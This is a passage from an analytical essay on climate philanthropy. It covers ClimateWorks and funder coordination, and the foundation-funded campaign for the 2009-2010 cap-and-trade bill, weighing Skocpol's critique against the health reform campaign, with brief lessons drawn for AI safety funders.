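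Edouard Morena, a lecturer at the University of London Institute in Paris who wrote a book on climate philanthropy, thinks much less changed. He describes "a very closed kind of network of funders", in which groups that do not share the funders' strategy struggle to get money because everyone has to approve of them. He also says the network's international work never seriously challenges American interests. Pera rejected this last claim, saying she never thinks about how to get the United States on board.

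The grants up to 2020 support Morena's first point. Many of the largest went to intermediaries with close ties to ClimateWorks or its main funders, such as the Energy Foundation and the European Climate Foundation. Kramer said the funders had kept paying these groups to get them to share information, but the payments had turned out to be unnecessary and would end within a year or two. He agreed that the image of an insiders' club did harm. The founders have stayed close to ClimateWorks, however. Nancy Lindborg of the Packard Foundation was chair of its board in August 2026 (Mountford and Lindborg 2026, *In conversation*).

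Morena's objection applies even if funders don't pool their money. Spreading money across ten funders helps an unfamiliar group only if they judge it independently, just as spreading it across campaigns helps only if the campaigns don't all depend on one vote. If each funder has a one in ten chance of backing the group, the chance that at least one backs it is about 65% when they decide separately, but 10% when all ten rely on the same shared opinion. Funders who talk to one another constantly may gradually come to rely on a shared opinion without anyone deciding to.

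ClimateWorks has tried to improve how it hears criticism. The ClimateWorks Foundation's *Listening to lead* (2025) discusses an anonymous survey of its grantees in 2024, the third since 2017. The Center for Effective Philanthropy ran the survey and compared the results with those from other foundations. The survey addresses the echo chamber that staff complained of, but not Morena's complaint, because it leaves out groups that never got a grant.

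### Growth without a centre

Climate philanthropy grew much larger after the redesign. The founders' pledges came to about $200 million a year in 2008. By 2020, foundations were giving about $1.9 billion a year to limit warming, and ClimateWorks' own grants that year equaled about 3% of the total. Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion in 2020, and by March 2022 his Earth Fund had made more grants than ClimateWorks had in 14 years.

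The Hewlett Foundation's *Why philanthropy must do more on climate change* reports that after 2009 climate funders began to share information, coordinated better and attracted new partners. ClimateWorks' new model may deserve some of the credit, since the first ClimateWorks had badly wanted new donors and failed to get them. But public alarm about the climate was also growing, and people who had made fortunes in technology were starting to give them away. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* describes ClimateWorks' share of the credit as hard to evaluate, which seems right. The growth does show that the field could expand without a dominant regranter.

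Some people in the field now think it has too little coordination. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *To Meet the Climate Challenge, Philanthropy Must Challenge Itself*, Laurence Tubiana and Christie Ulman, who both left government to lead climate philanthropies, welcome the new money but warn of "sprawl, redundancy, and dangerous distractions". They single out the $123 million or more that major donors put into carbon capture and storage in 2021. They call this "friendly fire" because they think heavy spending on technologies that are years from wide use gives an excuse to countries and companies that want to keep burning fossil fuels.

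The journalist Marc Gunther had made a related complaint in *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018). Some foundations funded a progressive movement that fought pipelines and linked climate change to racism and inequality, while Hewlett funded free-market think tanks, hoping to win over conservatives. Gunther thought these efforts worked against each other, because left-wing activists' positions on pipelines, gas and nuclear power put Republicans off.

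Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, a large environmental group that some of these foundations support, replied in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Defeatism About Philanthropy’s Role in Curbing Climate Change Unwarranted* (2018). He saw the range of approaches as a strength. By his figures, 87% of American carbon emissions came from states where Republicans held at least part of the government, so the movement needed support across the spectrum. He is right that it needed both kinds of ally, but that does not answer Gunther's point that winning one kind could mean losing the other.

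Redundancy and friendly fire need different remedies. A shared database can keep two foundations from accidentally paying for the same study, but if one funds carbon removal and another funds its opponents, they may know about each other's grants and still disagree. In 2021 ClimateWorks invited climate-justice groups to propose carbon removal projects, then learned that many of them opposed the whole idea. It met some of the critics, including Basav Sen of the Institute for Policy Studies, who said afterwards that they "kept going round in circles". A central regranter could have ended the argument by funding only one side, but that would have helped only if it had picked the right side.

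### Which kind of coordination failed

There is strong evidence against the form of central regranting that ClimateWorks first used, but weaker evidence against regranting in general. Even Gunther, a critic of climate philanthropy, credited the Energy Foundation, an older regranter, with laying the groundwork for renewable energy policies in 29 states. Tubiana and Ulman praise Tara, a newer regranter in Southeast Asia with about a dozen backers, for contributing to more ambitious energy policies there. ClimateWorks itself hosts the Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program, through which 17 funders, who sit on a steering committee, have put more than $50 million into cleaner cooling.

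These regranters have narrower jobs than the first ClimateWorks had, and at least in the Kigali programme the donors kept a formal say. ClimateWorks tried to organise a whole field around one plan, and one of its three founding donors had no seat on its board. Coefficient Giving has not had the same trouble, because it was built around a couple who had already decided to give. That could change now that it invites outside donors into its funds, so it would do well to decide early what say those donors will have.

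Agreement on priorities has a more mixed record. It made joint projects like the Kigali programme possible, but it also spread mistakes. Kramer told Swift that after the cap-and-trade defeat Hewlett realised its focus had been "too singular to one kind of policy solution and too technical". The 2030 yardstick remained in use after the regranting model that had produced it ended. One safeguard is to set some money aside for ideas that the other funders dislike. According to an account published by the Packard Foundation, the Climate Breakthrough programme picks individuals instead of institutions and supports each for at least three years. Its first grantee, in 2016, had a plan that many in philanthropy considered radical.

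Sharing information is the best of these forms of coordination, largely because it takes few resources and a foundation can ignore what it learns. AI safety funders could keep a common record of who funds what without agreeing on anything else. Morena's objection is a reason to leave funders' opinions of applicants out of that record, so that when one funder rejects a group, the next still judges it independently.

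## A large policy bet: the campaign for cap-and-trade, 2007-2010

Larry Kramer thought Hewlett had focused too exclusively on a national cap-and-trade law. The Senate had already turned the idea down three times. It voted against a cap by 55 to 43 in 2003 and by 60 to 38 in 2005. In 2008, a filibuster blocked a third bill, which won only 48 of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

By the end of 2008, the prospects for cap-and-trade looked much better. Both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, had supported a cap, and the election gave Democrats the White House and both houses of Congress for the first time in 14 years. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) recounts what followed. The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned the history, which draws on interviews with more than 75 people.

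### A deal with industry

The campaign began with the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups. It grew out of talks in 2004 between the heads of General Electric, the World Resources Institute and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). It went public in January 2007 with a call for federal legislation. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including five prominent environmental groups, several oil companies, DuPont, and Duke Energy, a utility with 20 coal-fired power plants.

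The environmental groups hoped that the companies would win over members of Congress from coal states. The companies thought regulation was coming and wanted to help write it. They had more reason to hurry after April 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate carbon dioxide under existing law. They preferred a single national market to EPA rules that might change with each president, or to 50 state programmes.

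USCAP worked by consensus, so it moved slowly. When the Senate took up the 2008 bill, only six of the companies and three of the environmental groups supported it. But on 15 January 2009, five days before Obama took office, the coalition published a blueprint that all its remaining members could accept. It called for cutting emissions by up to 80% from 2005 levels by 2050, with most of the cuts in the later decades. To hold down costs, companies would get many permits free at first. They could also use offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions somewhere the cap does not apply.

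The blueprint made business support look more solid than it was. Many USCAP companies also belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce or other trade associations that opposed climate legislation. The National Wildlife Federation left the coalition shortly before publication because it thought the time to settle for a compromise had not yet come.

### The bargaining in the House

Two Democrats, Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, wrote the House bill. Their first draft, in March 2009, ran to 648 pages and would have cut emissions to 20% below 2005 levels by 2020. It left open who would get the permits and whether they would have to pay. Obama had promised during his campaign to auction all the permits.

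Waxman, who chaired the committee in charge of the bill, settled the question industry by industry, in talks with companies and coal-state Democrats. The bill that emerged in May gave away 85% of the permits, most of them to electric utilities. The government would auction the other 15% and use the money to help low- and middle-income households with their energy bills. The emissions cut for 2020 shrank to 17%, while the target for 2050 stayed at 83%. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which had cautiously welcomed the draft, now opposed the bill, while EDF called it a breakthrough.

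Although supporters could offer permits in exchange for votes, the margins were narrow. Waxman's committee passed the bill by 33 to 25. Obama telephoned wavering members, and at a White House picnic on 25 June he took them aside one at a time. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) gives the date as 29 June, apparently by mistake. The bill was the first economy-wide limit on carbon to pass either chamber.

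### Sixty votes in the Senate

The backlash began at once. At town hall meetings that summer, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, called members who had voted for the bill "cap and traitors". Skocpol notes that well-funded advertising campaigns were meanwhile targeting the senators who would have to vote next. USCAP's members were also splitting over the bill. Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment, withdrew its support on the day of the House vote. ConocoPhillips came out against the bill because it thought oil refineries had received too few permits.

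The Senate had 58 Democrats and two independents who usually voted with them, exactly the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. But some of those Democrats represented states that depended on coal or oil. For each one who wouldn't support the bill, its backers needed a Republican vote.

Senators tried three times to write a cap-and-trade bill. McCain and Joseph Lieberman, an independent, nearly introduced one in February 2009, but McCain faced a hard primary election and dropped out. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, then wrote a bill that was stricter than the House version and kept the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases. The Republicans on her committee boycotted the vote in November, and the bill passed by 11 to 1 with no sign that any of them would support it. By then Lieberman was working with John Kerry, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, on a broader bargain in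 which Republicans would accept a cap on emissions in return for support for nuclear power, natural gas and offshore drilling.

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol but failed to reach a binding agreement. The leaders of USCAP had hoped for an American law by then, so that the United States could take the lead.

The Kerry, Graham and Lieberman effort also failed. Health care reform had taken up much of the Senate's time, and according to Skocpol, Republican senators ended up unanimously refusing to support any form of cap-and-trade. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, abandoned the legislation before it reached the floor because no version could get close to 60 votes.

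### What the foundations paid for

The best-known count of the foundations' money is in Matthew Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011). It covers 1,248 climate and energy grants, worth about $368 million in total, from nine foundations that had sponsored *Design to Win* or followed its advice. Nisbet later gave the period as 2008 to 2011, but the original data cover 2008 to 2010. Some records were missing, and he estimated the true total at more than $560 million.

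The largest recipient was the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that analysed and promoted cap-and-trade. It received $34.7 million, including $6.5 million from ClimateWorks for a "carbon cap project". Smaller grants funded allies, such as the $275,000 that the Energy Foundation gave the Truman National Security Project for a network of veterans who would speak about climate and energy. About half of all the money went to 25 groups, 14 of which were prominent supporters of cap-and-trade.

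It is harder to say how much of the money went towards the bill itself. Nisbet sorted the grants by their short descriptions, and those that mentioned an American emissions cap or carbon trading came to $39.6 million. Another $124 million or so went to grants for promoting climate or clean energy policy, with no specific policy named. Bartosiewicz and Miley collected the intermediaries' own figures, which can be used to check these estimates.

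| Source of the money | For a US cap or related policy | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine foundations, 2008–2010: grants that mention a cap or trading | $39.6 million | $368 million | 11% |
| The same, plus unspecified climate and clean energy policy | up to $164 million | $368 million | up to 45% |
| ClimateWorks, 2008 | about $15 million | about $75 million | nearly 20% |
| Energy Foundation, 2009 | $15.6 million | $90.4 million | 17% |
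| Energy Foundation, 2010 | $17.3 million | $96.6 million | 18% |

These shares are all approximate. Nisbet counted a grant's full value in every category he put it in, so the $39.6 million includes grants for which a cap was only one of several aims, and the $164 million counts some grants more than once. The Energy Foundation's figures also include work on state and local policy. But the foundations also gave $46 million in grants that included general support, which groups could use for the campaign, including some lobbying. A fair guess is that the bill accounted for between a tenth and a half of the $368 million, probably nearer the lower end.

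Paul Tewes, who ran a joint field and media campaign called Clean Energy Works, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that supporters of cap-and-trade spent at least $100 million on the Senate effort alone. His group received up to half of that, mainly from the Energy Foundation and the Sea Change Foundation, which belongs to a hedge fund manager. The environmental groups spent the rest. Their donors included rich individuals as well as foundations. One investor, Julian Robertson, gave EDF more than $40 million for climate work between 2005 and 2009.

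Nisbet thought the campaign for cap-and-trade might have been the best-financed political cause in American history. He estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, compared with $259 million for the conservative groups and trade associations opposing them. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) pointed out that his own figures for advertising favoured the opponents by nearly four to one, although, as Nisbet had acknowledged, some of those advertisements were about other issues. Only 19% of the environmental groups' climate spending went through 501(c)(4) organisations, which can lobby freely, while roughly two-thirds of their opponents' spending was free of the limits on charities. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to which side had more power, because it counts a dollar for a policy study the same as a dollar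 for lobbying.

### Did the funders stake everything on one law?

Jigar Shah, who founded the solar company SunEdison and watched the campaign closely, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the funders believed they had the best chance if they "put all of our eggs in one basket". His account supports the view that the funders put everything into cap-and-trade.

This is wrong about where the money went. *Design to Win* allotted less than a fifth of its budget to carbon policy, and that share had to cover both an international treaty and an American law.

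Much of the money also went abroad. The Energy Foundation spent about a third of its grants in 2009 and 2010 on China, nearly twice as much as it spent on American climate policy. ClimateWorks gave the Energy Foundation a third of its 2009 grants and 22% of its 2010 grants for work in the United States, though it also funded some American groups directly. Nisbet finds a smaller foreign share, with only about $30 million going to organisations outside the United States, but classifies American groups that worked internationally as American. The money spent in China could do good, for example through efficiency standards, even if cap-and-trade didn't get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

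But many of the grants depended on the same vote. A policy study, a poll and a veterans' network would lose most of their value if the bill they supported failed. Some of the forest work abroad also depended on the bill, since California Environmental Associates had wanted American climate legislation to let companies buy credits for protecting tropical forests. Hopes for Copenhagen depended partly on the bill too.

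Suppose a funder has $100 million and expects every dollar to do equal good if a carbon law passes. It spends $20 million on the campaign for the law, $40 million on projects that partly depend on the law, and $40 million on projects that don't. If the law fails, the campaign money achieves nothing and the partly dependent projects do half as much good. The funder loses 40% of the good it expected, although it spent only 20% of its money on the campaign.

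The climate funders probably stood to lose more than they had spent on the bill, but far from everything. Their grantees' time and attention were more concentrated on the bill than the funders' money was. EDF's 2009 strategic plan made a federal cap-and-trade law its top climate priority, and half of EDF's programme spending from 2008 to 2010 went to climate. Michael Parr, who represented DuPont in USCAP, recalled that the environmental groups were not ready to think about a Plan B when the economy collapsed. A funder can find this kind of dependence by asking what each grant would be worth if the bill failed.

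### A bad bet or a lost one

The bill's defeat does not show that funding the campaign was a mistake. That depends on whether the expected return was poor given what funders could have known at the time.

Suppose a campaign costs $200 million and the law it promotes would prevent $100 billion of damage. The campaign raises the chance of passage from 40% to 45%. Its expected value is then

5% × $100 billion = $5 billion,

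or $25 for every dollar spent. The law will still fail more often than not, and when it does, the funders will have nothing to show for their $200 million. They should nonetheless make the same bet again if they get the chance.

The return depends on the five points the campaign adds, not on the 45%. If a bill has a 90% chance of passing anyway, funding a campaign for it may achieve almost nothing. Funding a campaign for a bill with a 10% chance can be an excellent choice if the money raises that to 12%. Brest and James Wilsdon argued about a 5% to 10% chance, but that figure could not settle their dispute because it leaves out what the chance would have been without the money.

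Almost any campaign for such a valuable law would break even, since this one would need to raise the law's chance of passing by only a fifth of a percentage point. This campaign could still have been a bad bet if the $200 million could not have changed any votes, perhaps because the remaining senators had already made up their minds, or if the money would have done more elsewhere.

The campaign might also have done harm. Skocpol argues that the attempt to pass cap-and-trade provoked its opponents and left them stronger for later fights. If a failed campaign lowers the chance of a similar law later by two percentage points, then with a 55% chance of failure, the expected cost is 55% × 2% × $100 billion, or $1.1 billion. That is a large deduction from the $5 billion, but the campaign still looks like a good bet. The real damage could have been larger or smaller, but it did not permanently prevent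 climate legislation, since Congress passed a major climate law in 2022.

In January 2009 the bet looked reasonable because the president and many large companies supported the campaign. But the economy was shrinking faster than it had in half a century, and Obama wanted to do health care first. By November, with the Republicans boycotting Boxer's committee, the chance of reaching 60 votes was clearly worse. Funders did not have to commit all their money at the start, so they should have judged each new grant by the current odds. Even if a grant made sense in January, another for the same purpose could have been a poor one by the end of the year.

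### What lobbying did to the bill's chances

The five points in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how many points the funders' campaign really added. However, *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, a 2019 paper by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode in Nature Climate Change, estimates that corporate lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. The estimated chances were 55% without lobbying and 42% with it, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago where Rode works.

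Meng and Rode first used a prediction market, where people bet on whether cap-and-trade would become law, to help work out which companies stood to gain. They couldn't rely on companies' statements, since a company might support a bill in public while trying to weaken it. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains how they compared the bill's odds with companies' share prices. If a company's share price tended to rise when the odds rose, investors evidently expected the company to benefit, and if it fell, they expected the company to lose.

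The economists then compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending. Their statistical analysis suggested that companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain. They put this result into a game-theoretic model, in which each company decides how much to spend based on what it stands to gain or lose, and used the model to estimate what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying.

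They put the expected social cost of the lost 13 points at $60 billion in 2018 dollars. This implies a value for the whole law of

$60 billion ÷ 0.13 = about $460 billion,

or $4.6 billion for each percentage point. At that price the $100 million Senate campaign would have paid for itself by adding about a fiftieth of a point.

These figures have several limitations. The $60 billion estimate of climate damage depends on how much harm each ton of carbon dioxide is assumed to do, and it doesn't subtract the cost of cutting emissions. Share prices and betting odds reflect what investors and bettors believed, and they may have been wrong. The method also leaves out privately owned companies, which have no share price, such as Koch Industries, one of the bill's most prominent opponents. The 55% comes from the model, because no one can observe what would have happened without lobbying.

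The study also covers only corporate lobbying. It does not estimate how the advertising, the Tea Party protests or the foundations' grants affected the bill's chances. The 13 points are therefore not the effect of everything the opponents did, and the study does not show that an equal sum from philanthropy could have reversed that loss.

The study is still useful to funders. If losers lobby more effectively than winners, a coalition like USCAP cannot cancel out its opponents by matching their spending. emLab reports that extra lobbying brings diminishing returns on both sides. Waxman gave away most of his permits to win support, and the study suggests that he could have made the bill more likely to pass by giving them to different companies.

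The bill's defeat is only weak evidence that it was a long shot. Suppose an observer thinks the bill was equally likely to have had a 42% chance of passing or a 10% chance. It would fail 58% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. After the defeat, the observer should raise the probability that the chance was only 10% from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.58), or about 61%. Critics who call the campaign a bad bet therefore need evidence from how the funders and their grantees ran it.

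## Insider bargaining and outside pressure: why the bill failed

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, makes the fullest criticism of how funders and grantees ran the campaign. She argues that they paid for deals in Washington when they needed organised supporters in the states. The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned her report as well as Bartosiewicz and Miley's history. It gave all three authors a free hand but was not neutral, since it had backed a rival plan to pay the permit revenue to households.

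### Deals, members and advertisements

An insider strategy means pursuing policy through experts, negotiation and agreements with officials and companies. USCAP is a clear example, as its members' staff spent thousands of hours negotiating targets and who would get permits.

Groups that use outside pressure try to win policy by organising voters and their own members, who can reward or punish politicians. The Tea Party used this strategy against the bill, first by confronting members of Congress at town hall meetings and then by voting against moderate Republicans in primaries.

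Many groups both lobby and organize members. The Sierra Club, for instance, lobbies in Washington and has networks of members in many states. But a group with a long membership list can still exert little outside pressure if few of its members will act. In one survey, more than half of EDF's members said they did not really think of themselves as members, only as people who sent money.

The climate campaign bought a lot of paid advertising, which fits neither definition. Advertising can support a negotiation or an organising drive. A television ad may also change how people answer a poll, but it does not create a group that will visit a senator's office or remember the vote at the next election.

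### Four premises

Skocpol's case against the campaign comes down to four premises:

1. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate.
2. Wavering senators respond to organised constituents at home more than to experts, companies or polls.
3. The campaign spent its money on bargaining and advertising, and built little organisation in the states.
4. Organising on the scale of the health reform campaign would have moved enough votes.

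She does not list the premises this way, and she is more cautious about the fourth than many of her readers are. She mainly claims that an insider bargain was unlikely to succeed and that the next attempt would need a broad movement behind it. But a funder who takes the defeat as a reason to pay for organising is relying on the fourth premise, because if it is false, an organised campaign would have lost too.

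The climate bill lacked the 60 votes it needed under the Senate's ordinary process, but reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures, requires only a simple majority. Many Senate staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the bill was doomed once it had to go through the ordinary process. Harry Reid had raised reconciliation in March 2009, but Fred Krupp of EDF and Jim Rogers of Duke Energy talked him out of it, according to the journalist Eric Pooley. Kent Conrad, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, also opposed it, so it might not have been available whatever the campaigners wanted. Still, the bill faced the 60-vote hurdle partly because insiders chose not to pursue reconciliation.

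The best evidence that organised constituents matter comes from the bill's opponents. John McCain had dropped out of the climate effort with a hard primary ahead, in which he ended up facing a conservative radio host. In the spring of 2010 Bob Bennett of Utah, a long-serving conservative senator, lost his party's nomination to a challenge from the right. Other Republicans could see that they might face similar challenges.

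This evidence is a weaker guide for climate funders than it looks. McCain was afraid of Republican primary voters, and a network of unions and environmentalists could not have threatened him in the same way. Congressional staff also told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they doubted any amount of public support would have changed the result. But the same staff conceded that politicians avoid hard votes unless someone forces them, and people who work for politicians may not like to admit that pressure works.

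Skocpol's argument about where the money went has stronger support. The 1Sky coalition had been organising for a strong climate law since 2007. At its peak it had 643 partner groups, including youth, labour and religious organisations, and it recruited about 2,300 volunteers in 29 states. It raised about $5 million in three years. The Energy Foundation gave it a single grant of $200,000, and other large funders, including Sea Change, turned it down. One funder told co-founder Betsy Taylor, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference."

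Clean Energy Works, Paul Tewes's campaign for the Senate bill, received up to ten times as much as 1Sky. Tewes said that about 60% of its money went on media, mostly television. Out of $50 million, that would be

60% × $50 million = $30 million,

which leaves $20 million for everything else, including about 200 field staff in more than two dozen states. Skocpol puts the advertising alone at about $50 million, but Tewes was in a better position to know. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection, which had promised a $300 million media campaign over three years, also had organisers in the field, and its campaign and field staff grew to 240 for the Senate effort.

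The campaign did pay for some organising, perhaps tens of millions of dollars' worth, but it began late, and the organisers had few existing ties in the states where they were sent. Clean Energy Works started after the House had voted, when the Tea Party was already filling town halls. Its staff had to build support for a bill that others were still writing. Carl Pope, who then led the Sierra Club, said the campaign was designed for a short fight but faced a long one.

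Sarah Hansen's *Cultivating the Grassroots* (2012), written for the foundation watchdog the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, makes the complaint about environmental giving as a whole. Bartosiewicz and Miley cite its finding that between 2007 and 2009 only 15% of environmental grant money benefited marginalised communities and 11% went to social justice work. Hansen considered both kinds of grant critical to building grassroots support, but neither percentage measures organising. Cleaning up a polluted site in a poor neighbourhood could count towards the 15% without recruiting any activists, while a drive to sign up middle-class voters in Ohio might count towards neither figure. Skocpol, who might have been expected to agree with the report, thought Hansen was really asking for a fixed share of the money for small local groups, whether or not they had a role in national climate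 policy.

Much of the testimony about why funders neglected organising also comes from people who wanted funding for it. The Energy Foundation, which could have given the funders' side, declined to talk to Bartosiewicz and Miley.

### The health reform comparison

Skocpol's evidence for the fourth premise is the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that the same Congress passed in March 2010. It was just as complicated as the climate bill, and the Tea Party hated it just as much. She attributes the different outcome partly to a coalition called Health Care for America Now (HCAN).

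In early 2008 Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney, was considering two plans for a health campaign. It chose HCAN's plan over one from FamiliesUSA, an established consumer group. FamiliesUSA had proposed to work in 15 battleground states and leave the content of the reform open. HCAN proposed to link existing unions, community groups and consumer groups in all 50 states, and to have them agree on principles first. It wanted to be active in the districts of nearly all congressional Democrats, including those who already supported reform. Groups on its steering committee had to commit two staff members and $500,000 in cash and other resources.

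Atlantic gave about $27 million. Nonprofit Quarterly's *New Challenge for Health Coverage Advocates* lists $10.25 million in 2008 for USAction, one of the groups that launched the coalition, and $17 million for HCAN itself between 2009 and 2011. By Skocpol's count, other foundations and individual donors gave $6 million each, and member organisations paid $9 million in dues. That adds up to $48 million, though she gives the total as $47 million. Few climate funders could have made the same grant, because Atlantic was a Bermuda foundation, outside the tax rules that stop American private foundations from paying for lobbying.

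HCAN cast private insurers as the villains and campaigned unsuccessfully for a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which took away the Democrats' 60th vote, and many in Congress wanted to give up. HCAN dropped the public option but kept its local groups pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. Skocpol thinks this pressure probably helped the bill pass.

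The people she interviewed in the Senate disagreed, and all of them dismissed HCAN's efforts. She suspects that members of the House, where HCAN did more of its work, noticed them more. Atlantic was happy to claim some credit. The journalist Ben Smith reported that one of its executives called HCAN the "ground-game" of the reform effort, and that the White House was somewhat ambivalent about the foundation's work.

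Claims like Atlantic's are hard to check, but the largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for a study that tries to. It commissioned the study under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and lists it in *History of Philanthropy* (2022). *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, by the historian Benjamin Soskis, examines what philanthropy did and how good the evidence is for claims about its influence. It starts with Atlantic and HCAN, then turns to several other funders who worked for the law, as Soskis explained in HistPhil's *Philanthropy and Historical Research* (2015).

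The other funders' work shows that health reform had a strong inside campaign as well as a strong outside one, while the climate bill had mostly an inside campaign. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had paid for health policy studies since the 1990s, and by 2008 the leading Democratic candidates were all consulting the same few experts. Senators bargained with insurers and drug companies throughout. HCAN also bought advertising. Philanthropy Roundtable's *27 Million to Pass Obamacare* describes a $40 million budget meant mainly for political advertisements and organising, with $1.5 million of advertisements at the launch.

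The two bills also differed in ways that had nothing to do with how anyone campaigned.

| | Health reform | Cap-and-trade |
|---|---|---|
| Main new coalition | Unions, consumer groups and community groups | Companies and environmental groups |
| Start of the main field campaign | 2008 | After the House vote in June 2009 |
| Supporters' money | About $47 million for HCAN | At least $100 million for the Senate campaign |
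| Place on Obama's agenda | First | Behind health reform |
| Senate Democrats and their allies | All 60 voted for it | Some from coal and oil states opposed it |
| Republican votes needed in the Senate | None | Several |
| Votes needed in the Senate | 60 in December 2009, then a simple majority for the final changes | 60 |

HCAN's job was to keep Democrats united behind extending health insurance, which most of them had wanted for decades. A carbon cap divided them by region because it would cost states that mined or burned coal far more than it would cost California, and 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill. A climate version of HCAN would have had to win over Democrats from those states, and some Republicans as well.

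### Counting the missing votes

Past votes give a rough idea of how much organising would have had to achieve. In 2003 ten Democratic senators voted against a carbon cap and six Republicans voted for one. Suppose the same numbers had held in late 2009, when the Democrats and their allies had 60 seats. The bill would have started with

60 − 10 + 6 = 56 votes,

and organisers would have had to win over four of the ten Democrats. That is hard, but an early and well-funded network in those states might have managed it.

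By the summer of 2010, the Democrats and their allies were down to 59 seats and no Republican would support the bill. It would then have started with

59 − 10 = 49 votes.

Winning over all ten reluctant Democrats would have left the bill one vote short of 60. Under reconciliation, 50 senators and the vice president would have been enough, so the bill would have needed only one of the ten. There may have been more or fewer than ten reluctant Democrats, but either way, no amount of pressure on Democrats could have produced 60 votes in 2010 without Republican support.

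The fourth premise therefore depends on whether organising could have kept the support of a few Republicans, and Skocpol's research suggests that it could not. She uses scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for environmental measures. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Republican politicians moved away from environmental measures well ahead of their voters, which Skocpol attributes to pressure from business, conservative think tanks and wealthy donors.

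Then the voters began to follow. Skocpol cites research by the political scientist Frederick Mayer, who found that Fox News ran 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007. From February 2007, Fox mostly presented climate science as a hoax or a left-wing cause. Republicans' doubts about global warming rose sharply over the same period. Mayer's evidence can't prove that Fox caused the change, but the change began almost two years before Obama took office. A centre-left network that started work in 2008 would have come too late to prevent it and had little influence over people who watched Fox.

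Another difficulty with the idea of an HCAN for the climate is that the activists wanted a stricter bill, while the wavering senators wanted a weaker one. 1Sky eventually opposed the last big Senate bill because it would have taken away the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases. More organisers might have meant more opposition of this kind, unless they could persuade their followers to accept a compromise, as HCAN did over the public option.

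Skocpol's answer is "cap and dividend", the policy in a 39-page bill that the senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced in December 2009. It would have auctioned all the permits and returned most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. People might well be more willing to campaign for those payments than for free permits for electric utilities. In one poll, about three-quarters of Americans supported the idea. But Skocpol warns that support in polls matters little without an organisation behind it, and she accepts that the bill was not a realistic alternative at the time.

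### Who outspent whom

Nisbet's *Climate Shift* estimated that environmental groups had outspent their opponents. People argued fiercely over this estimate because if the bill's supporters had had far less money than their opponents, there would be less need to ask how they spent it.

According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, environmentalists objected to Nisbet's comparison of the two sides' spending, though they did not dispute his total for foundation grants. The comparison relied on tax filings that describe spending only in general terms, so he had to count environmental groups' climate and energy programmes as a whole. He also implied that the companies in USCAP had put a large part of their lobbying budgets behind the bill, which the filings could not show.

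Critics such as Joe Romm, who ran the blog Climate Progress, preferred to compare what each side spent trying to influence the public and Congress. Fossil fuel companies spent $76.1 million on advertising in the first four months of 2009, while Gore's Alliance spent $18.8 million during the drafting of the House bill. The gap in lobbying was wider. Bartosiewicz and Miley cite figures from the Center for Responsive Politics showing that, in the two years before Obama took office, electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while environmental groups spent about $35 million.

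But these lobbying figures have much the same flaw as Nisbet's. Each side counted its opponents' budgets more broadly than its allies'. The lobbying figures include spending on everything the companies lobbied about, from taxes to drilling permits, and some of the companies belonged to USCAP.

Robert Brulle, a sociologist and another critic of *Climate Shift*, offers probably the most useful way to settle the dispute over spending. Skocpol reports his estimate that, over recent decades, people spent considerably less on casting doubt on climate change and climate policy than on environmental causes. In his view, the two sides differed in how they used the money. Environmental groups spent theirs on developing solutions and hardly any on politics or culture, where their opponents spent all of theirs. Skocpol thinks the supporters of cap-and-trade had much less money than their opponents, but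 probably more than any earlier campaign for an environmental law.

Health reform passed against opponents with far larger budgets, which makes it hard to blame the climate bill's defeat on money alone. The health care industry spent $263.4 million on lobbying in the first half of 2009, more than any other industry, including oil and gas, and over five times what HCAN raised in two years. Not all of that lobbying opposed health reform, since insurers wanted a rule requiring people to buy insurance.

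### What the campaigners said

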